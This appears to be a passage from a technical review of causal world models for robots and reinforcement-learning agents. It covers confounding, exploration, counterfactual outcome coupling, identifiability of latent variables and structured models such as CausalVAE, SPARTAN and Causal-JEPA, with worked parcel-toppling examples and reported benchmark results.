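Exchangeability holds whenever the policy chooses from the same history that the model receives, plus independent random noise. *Counterfactual World Models* contrasts an autopilot that steers a boat from the model's own camera with a skipper who feels the current and steers against it. The camera doesn't record the current in either case, but only the skipper's steering carries information about it. *WhatIf* also distinguishes hidden state from confounding. Even if nobody knows a parcel's weight, the recorded toppling rate of 0.5 is the correct average effect as long as nobody's braking depends on that weight.

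Data from an autopilot that never turns hard satisfy exchangeability but not positivity. A modeller can detect the positivity failure by counting actions, but no such check exists for exchangeability. Logs can show the same raw toppling rate of 0.18 whether operators favoured light parcels when braking hard or braked at random in a warehouse where hard braking topples 18% of parcels. Even when all three conditions hold, they hold only for the histories in the records, and Yu warns that a policy optimised inside the model may lead to other histories.

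### Why human video breaks the conditions

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that large and varied collections of video are easier to obtain than trials of several actions from the same starting point. But video can leave out information that people act on. A person carrying a box feels its weight and adjusts their grip and pace, and the camera records only the adjustment. Exchangeability fails because the unrecorded weight affects both what the person does and how the box moves.

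Video also contains no record of the actions, so a modeller has to infer them from successive frames. By Bayes' rule, the probability that action a lies behind an observed outcome y is

p(a | h, y) = π(a | h) P(y | h, do(a)) / Σ_b π(b | h) P(y | h, do(b)),

if exchangeability holds. The inferred action therefore depends on π, the habits of the people in the video, as well as on physics.

Suppose a person pushing a trolley brakes hard one time in ten. A box falls off with probability 0.5 after hard braking and 0.05 after gentle braking, and the video does not clearly show how hard the person braked. When a box falls, the probability of hard braking is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045) = 0.53. When no box falls, it is 0.06. A program that always picks the more likely action labels every fall as hard braking and every other case as gentle braking. A world model trained on these labels will predict that a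 box always falls after hard braking and never after gentle braking. Consistency fails because the label "hard braking" includes cases in which the person braked gently.

Drawing each label at random with the correct probability would restore the rates of 0.5 and 0.05. But to calculate that probability, the program needs the rates the model was supposed to learn from the video. Clearer footage reduces this problem, but it still doesn't show the weight the person felt.

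### Causally correct partial models

A robot that collects its own data can create confounding too. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, such as MuZero's, which predict the future without generating every observation along the way. Partial models are fast, but the policy that produced the data reacted to the observations they skip, and leaving those observations out can confound the model's predictions.

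In the FuzzyBear example, an agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear earns 1, hugging the grizzly earns −0.5, and running away earns 0. If the agent commits in advance to visiting the forest and hugging whichever bear it meets, its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. A partial model receives the starting state and the two actions but not the kind of bear. Suppose its data come from an experienced agent that hugs 95% of teddy bears and 5% of grizzlies. The model then learns the average reward among the recorded hugs, which is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−0.5) = 0.925.

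The mistake matters once the agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Its best policy in the forest is to hug teddy bears and run from grizzlies, which earns 0.5 on average. A planner that uses the partial model estimates the forest's average reward at 0.925 and goes there.

The correction uses a variable b chosen so that the agent's observations can affect its action only through b. Rezende and colleagues can choose such a variable because, unlike most researchers who study causation, they design the agent. A convenient choice for b is the action the agent intends to take. The agent then carries out b, except that with a small probability it takes a random action instead. The model learns to predict b, and then to predict the outcome from b and the executed action.

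Suppose the experienced agent intends to hug when it meets a teddy bear and to run otherwise. In a rollout, the model draws "hug" or "run" as the intention with probability 0.5 each. Hugging earns 1 if the intention was to hug and −0.5 if it was to run, so the model correctly predicts a value of 0.25 for always hugging. A planner can also evaluate the rule "do what was intended" and correctly obtain 0.5. The occasional random actions are essential because without them the data would contain no hugs by an agent that had intended to run.

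To separate this effect from training error, Rezende and colleagues calculated what each model would learn from 500 random policies in FuzzyBear. As the data-collecting policy improved, the uncorrected model's value estimates became unrealistically high. The corrected model's estimates were always achievable and never below the value of the data-collecting policy. In tests with trained models, tree search with the uncorrected model kept choosing the forest over home, and it earned visibly less reward in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected model's rollouts ended with food about half the time, as they should, whereas the uncorrected model predicted food too often.

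The method protects predictions against changes in the policy but not against changes in the environment. It also requires access to the intention, which is unavailable for a human operator on video. Even when the predictions are correct, the representation may not be sufficient. If the data-collecting agent acts at random, b carries no information about the bear, and the model correctly predicts 0.25 for hugging but can't be used to tell when to hug. A parcel model that predicts 0.5 for every hard stop is correct in the same limited way.

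### Imitating actions and comparing them

Some robot systems predict a future and then infer an action consistent with it. Yu compares these world-action models with two alternatives. Behaviour cloning predicts the demonstrator's next action directly from the history. World-model policy learning predicts the outcome of each candidate action and chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. The comparison is entirely theoretical and assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

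If a world-action model trains only on demonstrations, and samples its futures and actions with the probabilities it has learned, it behaves exactly like a behaviour-cloned policy. It draws a future y with probability p(y | h) and then an action with probability p(a | h, y). Averaged over futures, the probability of each action is

Σ_y p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h),

which is how often demonstrators took that action after that history. Predicting the future first may still help in practice, because video offers richer training signals and finite networks may find the two-step task easier. Yu accepts these advantages but argues that they are not evidence that a system can compare the effects of actions.

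The equality fails if the system selects futures instead of sampling them. Suppose a future with action 0 has probability 0.6 and one with action 1 has probability 0.4. A system that always picks the likelier future takes action 0 every time, whereas the demonstrators took it 60% of the time.

A predictor that ignores the candidate action has an error that training cannot remove. With a heavy parcel, the probability of toppling is 0 under gentle driving and 0.9 under hard braking. If a tester asks about the two equally often, the best single answer is 0.45. The expected log loss of a predictor that gives this answer is 0.526 nats higher than that of one that uses the action. Yu proves that this excess loss always equals the information that the chosen action carries about the outcome.

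A perfectly trained world-action model still contains what a planner needs for actions in the data. Multiplying its two probabilities and dividing by p(a | h) gives p(y | h, a). This equals the effect of setting the action if the three conditions hold. The designer then has to fix each candidate action and compare the outcomes.

Yu gives an example of how much a single experiment can help when the conditions fail. A demonstrator always takes action 0 and earns 1/2. Action 1 earns 1 in one environment and 0 in another, and the records are the same in both. A learner that chooses action 1 with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second. Its worst-case regret is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Both kinds of imitator always choose action 0, so their worst-case regret is 1/2. Trying action 1 once reveals which environment the learner is in, so it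 can reduce its regret to zero.

### Random and curious exploration

The parcel robot can run the same kind of experiment by using a random number generator to choose when to brake hard. The choice then cannot depend on the weight, so there is no confounding even if z lacks the label. Random braking also fills the gap in coverage, and keeping the label in z then lowers the training loss. With 100 hard stops for each weight, the standard error of each toppling rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, but about 100 of the 200 parcels will topple, and some will break.

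Purely random actions rarely lead to situations that require a particular sequence. Suppose a strap works loose only after five hard stops in a row. A robot that brakes hard with probability 0.1 at each step will do this about once in 100,000 attempts. Rezende and colleagues reject state-independent actions as a general remedy because reaching anything interesting with them in complex environments would take an enormous amount of data.

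Reward-free exploration sends the agent to such situations on purpose. Before anyone specifies a task, the agent learns how to reach each part of the environment and tries every action there, so that a planner can later use the same records for any reward. Curiosity-driven exploration instead rewards the agent for visiting places where its model predicts badly. In a simple version, the agent can get stuck watching a lamp that flickers at random, because the model's prediction error never falls. One remedy is to train several models and reward the agent where they disagree. Once all of them predict that the lamp will be on half the time, the agent no longer gets a reward for watching it.

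However, disagreement between the models depends on the representation. If none of them has access to the label, they will all come to predict the same toppling rate, 0.5, and the robot will stop exploring hard braking. The remaining uncertainty looks like chance, although an encoder that kept the label could remove about half of it. A robot that explores with a poor representation can therefore stop before it has collected the data needed to improve that representation.

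An exploring agent avoids confounding if the model receives everything the agent's choices depend on. However, the agent's data still cover only the mechanisms it has encountered. Exploring a dry floor can't reveal how plastic boxes slide on a wet one, so the designers would have to wet the floor in some of the training runs. Each trial also still yields only one outcome.

### Reweighting and policy-conditioned models

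When experiments are too dangerous or expensive, a modeller can try to get more out of existing logs. Importance weighting makes records from one policy resemble records from another. It gives each record the weight ψ(a | b)/p(a | b), where p is the probability that the old policy took the recorded action a, ψ is the probability that the new policy would take it, and b is the information on which the old policy acted.

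In the logs of the less careful operators, b is the label. To imitate a policy that brakes hard with half of all parcels, the modeller gives each hard stop with a light parcel a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each one with a heavy parcel a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted toppling rate is 0.5, which is correct. But 1,000 hard stops now carry only about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, because the result depends mainly on the 100 heavy parcels. If operators had braked hard with one heavy parcel in 1,000, the weight would be 500. If they had never braked hard with a heavy parcel, reweighting would not work. Rezende and colleagues add that the modeller has to refit the model for each new policy.

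Reweighting also has a limited effect. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that if a model can represent the correct prediction for every history and action, positive weights that depend only on those inputs do not change the best solution. The weights matter when data or capacity is limited, because they determine which errors training reduces first. Even then, they may not make an encoder keep the right fact. In the earlier example of a one-bit latent state, giving the hard stop more importance in training would not help, because even at that step, storing the tape's colour reduces the loss more than storing the parcel's weight.

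Adversarial counterfactual environment model learning (ACEM), which Xiong-Hui Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant for cases where the new policy is not known in advance. Its algorithm, GALILEO, trains an adversarial policy to find behaviour whose outcomes the model predicts badly, then trains the model on data weighted towards that behaviour. Yu and colleagues take "counterfactual" in the name to mean interventional, since the method does not hold chance events fixed. The method moves training closer to the worst-case standard of sufficiency, but the weights can only emphasise recorded actions and cannot correct for a label that nobody logged.

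A policy-conditioned model takes a description of the policy as an extra input and trains on records from several policies. Suppose z lacks the label and a share s of an operator's hard stops involve heavy parcels. The toppling rate is then 0.1 + 0.8s, which is 0.1 for the careful operators, 0.18 for the less careful ones and 0.5 for random braking. A model that has learned this relationship could correctly predict 0.9 for an operator who brakes hard only with heavy parcels, even if no such operator appears in the records. If the description reveals s, the model can predict the average for each policy despite the confounding, but it does not help a planner decide whether to brake hard with the parcel now on the tray. With a sufficient state, the policy's description would be redundant, because the effect of an action would not depend on who chose it.

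### Outcome pairs from a simulator

A designer can rerun a simulator from a saved state with the same random seed to get a second outcome under the same chance events, which physical trials cannot provide. *WhatIf* proposes to train and test a model of robot manipulation on pairs of such outcomes, but it describes planned experiments and reports no results.

The pairs are only as trustworthy as the simulator's internal rules. A simulator that computes U for one action and −U for the other has the right distribution for each action, but its pairs are wrong if the real outcome is U for both. *WhatIf* also proposes a training loss that doesn't need pairs. The model predicts the alternative outcome, infers the chance events from that prediction, and is trained to recover the original outcome. This rules out incoherent answers but does not identify the true coupling. For example, if the original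 outcome is 1.3, the (U, −U) model predicts −1.3, infers U = 1.3 and recovers the original outcome as accurately as the (U, U) model does.

When learning a policy, using the wrong coupling may add noise without adding bias. *Look Back* uses the outcomes of alternative actions as a baseline, so that an action gets credit only for doing better than the alternatives would have done under the same luck. It proves that the average update is correct for any coupling that agrees with the environment's transition probabilities, so the choice of coupling affects only the noise. The difference between the outcomes of a and a′ has a variance of 0 under (U, U), 2 if the two outcomes are independent and 4 under (U, −U). A badly chosen coupling can therefore make learning slower than ordinary simulation would.

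Where pairs are unavailable, *Look Back* trains an ordinary diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Running the model backwards from an observed frame gives the noise that would have produced it, and running it forwards again with a different action gives the alternative frame. The paper tests this on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps or ducks to avoid obstacles that appear at random. Over 15 training runs, agents trained with these counterfactuals collided with 3.77% of obstacles, compared with 7.89% for agents trained with the same kind of world model but without counterfactuals. The spread was 1.15 percentage points for the counterfactual agents and 14.10 for the others, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the difference.

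### Reusing what the model failed to predict

*Counterfactual World Models* replaces the missing pairs with an assumption about physics. A boat sets a heading while a hidden current pushes it. The world model predicts that the boat will end up 10 metres east, but it is observed at 13 metres. For another heading, the model predicts 4 metres. If the current would have pushed the boat equally far either way, the boat would have ended up at 4 + 3 = 7 metres. In general, with μ(z, a) as the model's average prediction, the estimate for action a′ is

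observed outcome + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a).

This method requires no retraining and no pairs. It is exact if the disturbance adds the same amount under every action. Otherwise, its expected squared error is the variance of the individual effect of switching actions. Over a short time step h, forces from the action and the disturbance add up, and they affect each other only through the small movements they have already caused. The error, as a share of the variance due to the disturbance, therefore shrinks in proportion to h².

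The experiments use simulated robots and vehicles, rendered as images and processed by fixed pretrained encoders. In each trial, the simulator applies a hidden disturbance and a randomly chosen action, then replays the same disturbance with three other actions to produce the true counterfactual outcomes. The model never trains on these replays. The four main environments are a robot hand, a ball and cup, a reaching arm and a liquid-carrying task, each with 8,000 training episodes. The score is the share of variance in the counterfactual outcomes that the model's predictions explain, and a negative score means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

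| Prediction for the alternative action | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Observed outcome, copied unchanged | 6.7 to 43.5% |
| Learned world model alone | 38.1 to 45.6% |
| True simulator, averaged over disturbances | 49.1 to 51.1% |
| Learned world model with the residual of the same event | 85.6 to 95.7% |
| Learned world model with the residual of another event | −14.6 to 6.3% |

The comparison with the true simulator is the most informative because it shows that one observed outcome can be more useful than a perfect model of average effects. An underwater vehicle needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90 to 94%. The corrected predictions also improved planning in hindsight. In 35 to 69% of events, the method found an action that would have reached the goal under the disturbance that had just occurred, compared with 14 to 23% for a planner that used the true simulator without the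 observed outcome.

The actions in these tests were random and covered the whole permitted range, so the design removed confounding and gaps in coverage. The results therefore concern only coupling, and they depend on the additive assumption. When the disturbance was a fault that scaled the command, like a worn motor, applying the correction to the image features explained only 6 to 11% of the variance, compared with 41 to 42% for the uncorrected model. For (U, −U), the correction would make the expected squared error four times as large as ignoring the outcome would, and no test on ordinary records would reveal the increase.

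The accuracy of the correction also depends on the representation. For the boat in a uniform current, the correction is exact when applied to position. But it leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat when applied to raw pixels, and the error is more than twice as large as when the outcome is ignored. A latent state can therefore contain everything needed to predict interventions and still be in the wrong form for this kind of counterfactual.

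The assumption also fails for contact and impact, including toppling. Suppose heavy parcels topple with an average probability of 0.9 under hard braking and 0.3 under softer braking, with toppled coded as 1 and upright as 0. If a heavy parcel stayed upright under hard braking, the estimate of its outcome under softer braking is 0 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, which is impossible. To find out what would have happened to that parcel, an investigator needs to know how braking topples it, such as a rule that softer braking never topples a parcel that hard braking leaves standing.

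## Training objectives and model structures meant to carry over to new interventions

A designer who cannot collect more data can still change the training loss and the model's structure. The loss affects whether z keeps the label, and the structure affects whether the model can combine effects it learned separately. Neither change supplies a toppling rate that is missing from the records.

### What reconstruction keeps

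A reconstruction loss usually sums the squared errors between the decoder's image and the real one. Suppose the label fills 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, about 0.1% of the total, and these pixels are black (0) for heavy parcels and white (1) for light ones. If z omits the label, the decoder does best by drawing these pixels grey (0.5), which adds 0.25 per pixel to the loss, or 1 in total. A 1.6% error in the brightness of the whole image adds the same amount, since 4,096 × 0.0156² ≈ 1. An encoder with enough capacity records both the label and the lighting, but one with little capacity may record a slight drift in the lighting and lose the label.

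Once the label is out of view, the model can reconstruct the current image without it. A designer could instead train the decoder to reconstruct the pickup image from every later state. The encoder would then have to keep the label for the whole trip, even if the robot always drove gently. It would also have to keep the tape colour and everything else in that image, because the loss penalises errors in details that never matter as well as in details that matter under hard braking.

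### Latent prediction and collapse

JEPA models predict the next latent state instead of pixels, so the encoder can leave a randomly flickering lamp out of z. But training must prevent collapse, in which the encoder maps every history to the same constant.

Several methods are meant to prevent the encoder from mapping every observation to the same latent state. Contrastive methods push the latent states of unrelated observations apart. Other methods take the prediction targets from a second "teacher" encoder that the prediction loss does not update directly. VICReg penalises coordinates of the latent state z that vary too little or duplicate one another. LeJEPA pushes the whole distribution of latent states towards a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates, which a constant encoder cannot produce.

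LeJEPA has no separate predictor and trains the encoder to give related observations, such as two successive frames, similar latent states. If a coordinate has variance 1 and its successive values have correlation ρ, their expected squared difference is 2(1 − ρ). This is 0.02 for a slowly changing coordinate with ρ = 0.99 and 1 for a fast one with ρ = 0.5. An encoder with too few coordinates to represent everything will therefore keep the slow ones, which add less to the loss.

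Training on the gentle-driving records this way could favour an encoder that keeps the label. A parcel's weight does not change during a trip, so its correlation between frames is 1 and its prediction loss is zero. If the encoder receives the whole history, remembering the label gives it a coordinate that varies from parcel to parcel, as the anti-collapse term requires, without adding to the prediction loss. But this training would favour the tape colour and serial number equally, and the encoder might drop a fast wobble that is the best warning of a fall.

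### Predicting many rewards

A model that predicts several rewards separately must keep the information that each one depends on. Suppose a parcel can arrive upright, dented or toppled. One reward is 1 if the parcel is upright and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if it is toppled and 0 otherwise. Correct predictions of both rewards for every action determine the probabilities of all three outcomes, and therefore the expected value of any reward an operator later assigns to those outcomes. With n outcomes, n − 1 suitably chosen rewards are enough. Predicting only the sum of the rewards would not work, because different outcome probabilities can give the same sum.

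Adding rewards means z has to predict more outcomes, but it doesn't add interventions. Under gentle driving, light and heavy parcels have the same expected value for all these rewards, so the encoder can still map them to the same z. Training on many goals helps with hard braking only if some goals make the robot brake hard.

### Composing separate mechanisms

Structure can let a model cover combinations of conditions that nobody has recorded. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, so an unrestricted joint distribution has 1,023 free probabilities. If each variable has at most two direct causes, it needs at most four conditional probabilities, one for each combination of its causes' values, so all ten variables need at most 40.

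In the warehouse, toppling depends on weight and braking, and skidding depends on the box's material and the floor. Suppose the records include hard braking on a dry floor and gentle driving on a wet one, but never hard braking on a wet floor. A heavy plastic box stays upright under hard braking with probability 0.1, and it skids with probability 0.7 when the robot pushes it across a wet floor. A model with separate mechanisms multiplies these probabilities and predicts that the box will stay upright and then skid with probability 0.07. An unstructured network might give the same answer, but its training loss doesn't require it to.

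This calculation can go wrong if the model's graph is missing an arrow. For example, if the wheels slide on the wet floor, the robot slows down less sharply and a heavy parcel might topple with probability 0.4 instead of 0.9, but the graph has no arrow from the floor to toppling. The missing arrow cannot be detected from the records, and a training penalty on the number of arrows favours leaving it out. The variables can also be wrong, for example if one coordinate of z mixes weight with position. Even with the right graph and variables, the model needs data for each mechanism. The gentle-driving records supply only two of the four toppling probabilities, and factorising the model does not supply the others.

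Mechanisms may also change together. *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) builds on the hypothesis that natural changes affect only a few mechanisms at a time. A driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road must position the car differently but still stops at red lights. A modeller who relies on this hypothesis can relearn one mechanism and keep the rest. But if a cold night covers the floor with condensation and stiffens the robot's brakes, a modeller who updates only the rule for the floor will still mispredict how the robot brakes.

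### A test where the variables are known

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether separate mechanisms help an agent avoid harmful actions. It used seven random causal networks as environments, five with 10 variables and two with 20. The training data for each network covered 10,000 steps. At each step, with probability 0.5, the experimenter set one randomly chosen variable to a value between −1.5 and 1.5. In the test, a planner chose among six actions and had to keep a safety variable below a threshold for three steps. The actions affected that variable through other variables, so the planner needed a model of indirect effects. Some test actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training.

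The structured model had a small network for each variable and learned which other variables fed into that network. The unstructured models were a variational autoencoder, a recurrent model similar to Dreamer, and a small Transformer. Madapathi also ran each of these with a "do-wrapper", which overwrites the variables that an action sets and lets the model predict everything else. This separates mistakes about an action's direct effects from mistakes about its later effects.

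The scores below measure safety violations on a scale from 0, for a planner with the true noise-free dynamics, to 1, for a planner that assumes actions have no effect.

| Model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms for observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The same, without a penalty on arrows | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
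| Best unstructured model, with do-wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Separate mechanisms for learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With observed variables, the structured model recovered the graph exactly in all 15 runs on the 10-variable networks. It also had a lower three-step prediction error than the unstructured models in all 396 paired comparisons. In planning, its advantage over the best unstructured model was within the noise for single-variable actions in the smaller networks. The advantage was clearer for unfamiliar two-variable actions, but it almost disappeared without the penalty on arrows. So in this experiment, finding the sparse graph mattered more for new combinations than having a separate network for each variable.

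The same architecture did worst when it had to learn its own variables. An action on observed variable 3 changed latent coordinate 3, but nothing in training made that coordinate represent variable 3. Correcting this with the do-wrapper improved its score on single-variable actions in the smaller networks from 0.68 to 0.34. Removing the penalty on arrows and training on pairs of outcomes with the same noise helped even more, giving a score of 0.20, the lowest for those actions. Learned variables can therefore work when the data constrain them better.

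Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim that the structured model was 36 times safer than a Transformer. The original structured model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. The Transformer had failed because the unsafe actions used values between 1.6 and 2.5, outside the training range. When the values came from inside that range, its violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The earlier test had measured extrapolation to larger values rather than the ability to model indirect effects.

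The new experiments still give the structured model an advantage, because their environments have the form it assumes. Each action has a known target, and causes take effect after one step. All the variables are also visible, though with some noise, whereas a robot with a camera first has to work out what the variables are from its images.

### When training recovers the true variables

Identifiability results give conditions under which an encoder recovers the variables that generated its observations. Sufficiency is a weaker requirement than recovering those variables. If z is any invertible function of the environment's full state, it loses no information, so it is sufficient for every action sequence even if its coordinates look nothing like weight or position. The coordinates matter when a designer wants to separate mechanisms or edit one fact.

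Suppose an encoder rotates a parcel's weight w and position p by 45 degrees, so that the encoder's coordinates are (w + p)/√2 and (p − w)/√2. For a parcel with w = 1 and p = 0, these are 0.71 and −0.71. Setting the first coordinate to zero changes the parcel to w = 0.5 and p = −0.5, which halves its weight and also moves it.

Without further assumptions, even unlimited observations do not identify the variables, since many sets of variables can produce the same images. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, found assumptions under which LeJEPA's two training terms are enough. The true state consists of N independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and at each step every variable changes by the same rule:

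z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. An unknown process turns the state into an observation, and the encoder has N outputs. If these outputs have a standard Gaussian distribution and the expected squared difference between successive outputs is as small as possible, then the encoder recovers the true state up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof splits each output into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts in the true variables. The part of degree d has a correlation of ρ^d between successive steps. With ρ = 0.9, this is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. Any nonlinear part lowers the correlation and raises the loss, so the best outputs are linear. Since the outputs must also be uncorrelated and have variance 1, the linear map can only rotate or reflect the state.

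The argument relies on the equal rates of change. If one variable had ρ = 0.9 and another ρ = 0.5, the quadratic part of the slow variable would have a correlation of 0.81, higher than the fast variable's 0.5. An encoder that only had to keep its outputs uncorrelated could then record the slow variable twice, once as it is and once squared, and drop the fast one. Requiring the outputs to be jointly Gaussian rules out that particular encoder.

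Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds with independent variables, additive noise, and a distribution that stays the same over time, the Gaussian world is the only one in which every best encoder is linear. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a parcel that is either light or heavy, because its weight isn't Gaussian.

No training run reaches the exact optimum. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the outputs are otherwise perfectly scaled and uncorrelated, the expected squared error in the recovered state is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For δ = 0.018 and ρ = 0.9, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. Raising ρ to 0.99 with the same δ raises the bound to 1.7, so the guarantee is weaker when successive frames are nearly identical.

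They also show that planning in the recovered state gives the same plans and values as planning in the true state, if the costs do not change under rotation and the planner has the correct effects of each action. The encoder theorem does not supply those effects because it uses pairs of observations without actions. The transition rule it recovers describes only how the state changed in the data, so a robot with a perfectly recovered state would still need to learn separately how hard braking changes that state.

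The theorem also assumes that a single observation contains every variable, as does a related result in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), which studies world models built on a fixed, pretrained image encoder. That result requires, among other conditions, that different states give different distributions of the current image's embedding and that later images carry enough information to tell states apart. Halfway down the aisle, light and heavy parcels look the same, and under gentle driving they continue to look the same, so the weight fails both conditions. Theorems of this kind can explain how an encoder recovers variables that affect the images, but they do not cover information from a label that appeared in an earlier image and that the encoder did not retain.

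Recovery up to a rotation still leaves weight and position mixed together in the coordinates of z. *DSReg* (2026) therefore aims for a stronger guarantee, in which each coordinate matches one true variable and only the order and signs remain unknown. An engineer who had identified the coordinate for weight could then change the weight by changing that one number.

### Adding identifiable coordinates to a pretrained model

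Auxiliary information about the circumstances of each observation can make the true variables easier to identify. In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) trained a diffusion model on videos and froze it. They then trained a small network to turn the model's internal representation into new coordinates, using auxiliary information such as the time, the strength of gravity or the commands sent to a robot. In theory, the small network recovers the true variables up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one, if the frozen representation keeps all the information about the state, the auxiliary information changes the state's behaviour in enough different ways, and several technical conditions hold.

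In practice, the learned coordinates contained almost all the information about the true state but did not separate it into the true variables. For a simulated two-legged robot, a regression from the best versions of the coordinates explained essentially all the variance in the true state, but the average correlation between a true variable and its matching coordinate was only about 0.63. On videos of falling objects, the method recovered the causal graph exactly, but the researchers had given it the number of causes of each variable and had used the known physical states to align the coordinates before searching for the graph.

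To measure the effects of interventions, they ran 100 pairs of simulations, restoring the robot simulator to the same state for both runs in a pair. They changed one velocity command in one of the runs and followed both for a second. The table compares the average effect on the robot's velocity at the end of that second with the effect predicted from one version of the learned representation. The relative error covers the whole second, and a model that predicted no effect would score 1.

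| Change in command | Effect in simulator | Predicted effect | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, +0.25 | 0.0461 | 0.0281 | 0.57 |
| Forward, −0.25 | −0.0129 | −0.0042 | 0.71 |
| Sideways, +0.17 | 0.0084 | 0.0107 | 0.57 |
| Sideways, −0.17 | −0.0049 | −0.0014 | 0.40 |

The predicted effects had the right sign, but most were too small. The immediate response was especially hard to predict. One step after the forward command rose by 0.25, the simulated velocity had changed by 0.0273 and the predicted velocity by only 0.0025. A model trained directly on the true state was much more accurate for forward commands, so part of the error comes from the representation. All of the test commands lay within the range of the training commands, so the experiment supports using the model to predict the effects of familiar kinds of control in new runs, but not the effects of commands stronger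 than any the robot had received.

### Anchoring a causal graph to the measured state

A designer with a simulator can use its true state to set what each latent variable represents. In *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026) added a module based on this idea to eight existing world models. They first trained the encoder and dynamics model as usual, then froze both and trained the module to pass the latent state through a causal graph. This training penalized cycles in the graph and, where the simulator's state was available, used an extra loss to tie the module's output to it. Finally, they retrained the dynamics model on a mixture of the original and modified latent states.

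The identifiability theorem relies on the extra loss. It assumes that the module's output determines the true simulator state exactly, with no freedom to redefine the coordinates. Given correct variables, perfect optimisation and unlimited data, the module then recovers the right graph. For a robot with no measurement of weight, getting the correct variables is the difficult part.

The tests changed part of the state in a simulator, such as an object's position, and computed the resulting observation. The model had to rank this observation above other candidates. The results below show how often the model ranked the correct observation first, averaged over the eight world models.

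| Benchmark | Without module | With module | World models improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 / 0 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 / 3 |
| 2D shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 / 4 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 / 3 |

Most of the average gain comes from the gravity benchmark, where two world models account for much of it. The module also made some ordinary predictions worse. For example, one chemistry model's accuracy at choosing the real next observation fell from 99.5% to 16.0%.

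An ablation on the gravity benchmark raises doubts about whether the causal graph produced the gain. After interventions, the unmodified model scored 11.5% and the full method scored 31.0%. When Ding and colleagues bypassed the causal module but kept the rest of the training procedure, the score was still 27.7%. The other changes to training account for about five-sixths of the improvement, although the researchers attribute the gains to structural constraints.

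### Objects and sparse interactions

Many designers choose objects as the parts of a model because objects can often be separated in camera images without any knowledge of physics. An object-based encoder gives each object its own vector, called a slot. Kim points out that dividing the state into objects is not enough to predict the effects of interventions, because a model also has to represent how a change to one object affects the others.

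Lei and colleagues' SPARTAN is a Transformer that learns which objects influence each prediction. An ordinary Transformer gives every object some weight, and a low weight does not prove that the object is irrelevant. SPARTAN instead switches each connection on or off depending on the current scene. For example, two billiard balls that are far apart have no connection until just before they collide. Training removes as many connections as it can, including indirect ones through several layers, while keeping the prediction error near that of a fully connected model.

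The researchers tested SPARTAN on a version of Pong with altered dynamics, a two-dimensional physics simulation called CREATE, and real traffic data. In Pong, SPARTAN's graphs differed from the true ones by 1.5 connections on average, compared with 6.4 for an ordinary Transformer, even though the researchers chose the most favourable threshold for reading a graph from the Transformer. In CREATE, the figures were 1.2 and 6.3. Prediction errors differed far less, at 8.60 and 8.83 in Pong, 247 and 266 in CREATE, and 0.52 and 0.51 in traffic. So two models can predict ordinary scenes almost equally well while relying on very different connections.

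When the researchers removed objects that had no causal effect on the prediction, SPARTAN's error changed much less than the Transformer's. SPARTAN also adapted better to altered dynamics after seeing five short recordings, including cases in Pong that combined changes it had seen only separately. SPARTAN adapts by adjusting a single vector that describes the change, whereas the researchers retrained the Transformer's weights, so its better adaptation reflects both the model's structure and the method of adaptation.

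SPARTAN received accurate object outlines for Pong and CREATE, so those tests do not show that it can find the objects itself. Lei and colleagues expect it to struggle with behaviour unlike any in training, such as a ball that teleports. Adjusting the vector may not be enough to describe such a change, though the model could eventually learn it if all its weights were retrained.

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses the training task, instead of a penalty, to make a model learn interactions. A model can often predict where an object will be by extending its previous movement. Causal-JEPA blocks this shortcut by hiding some objects' slots at every step of the recorded history except the first. The model then has to infer the missing movements from the other objects and, where available, the agent's actions.

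They tested the method on CLEVRER, a dataset of videos of colliding objects, with questions about each video. The table compares models with the same architecture and seven slots per scene.

| Objects hidden in training | All questions correct | Counterfactual questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 84.6% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 63.6% |
| 4 | 89.4% | 68.8% |

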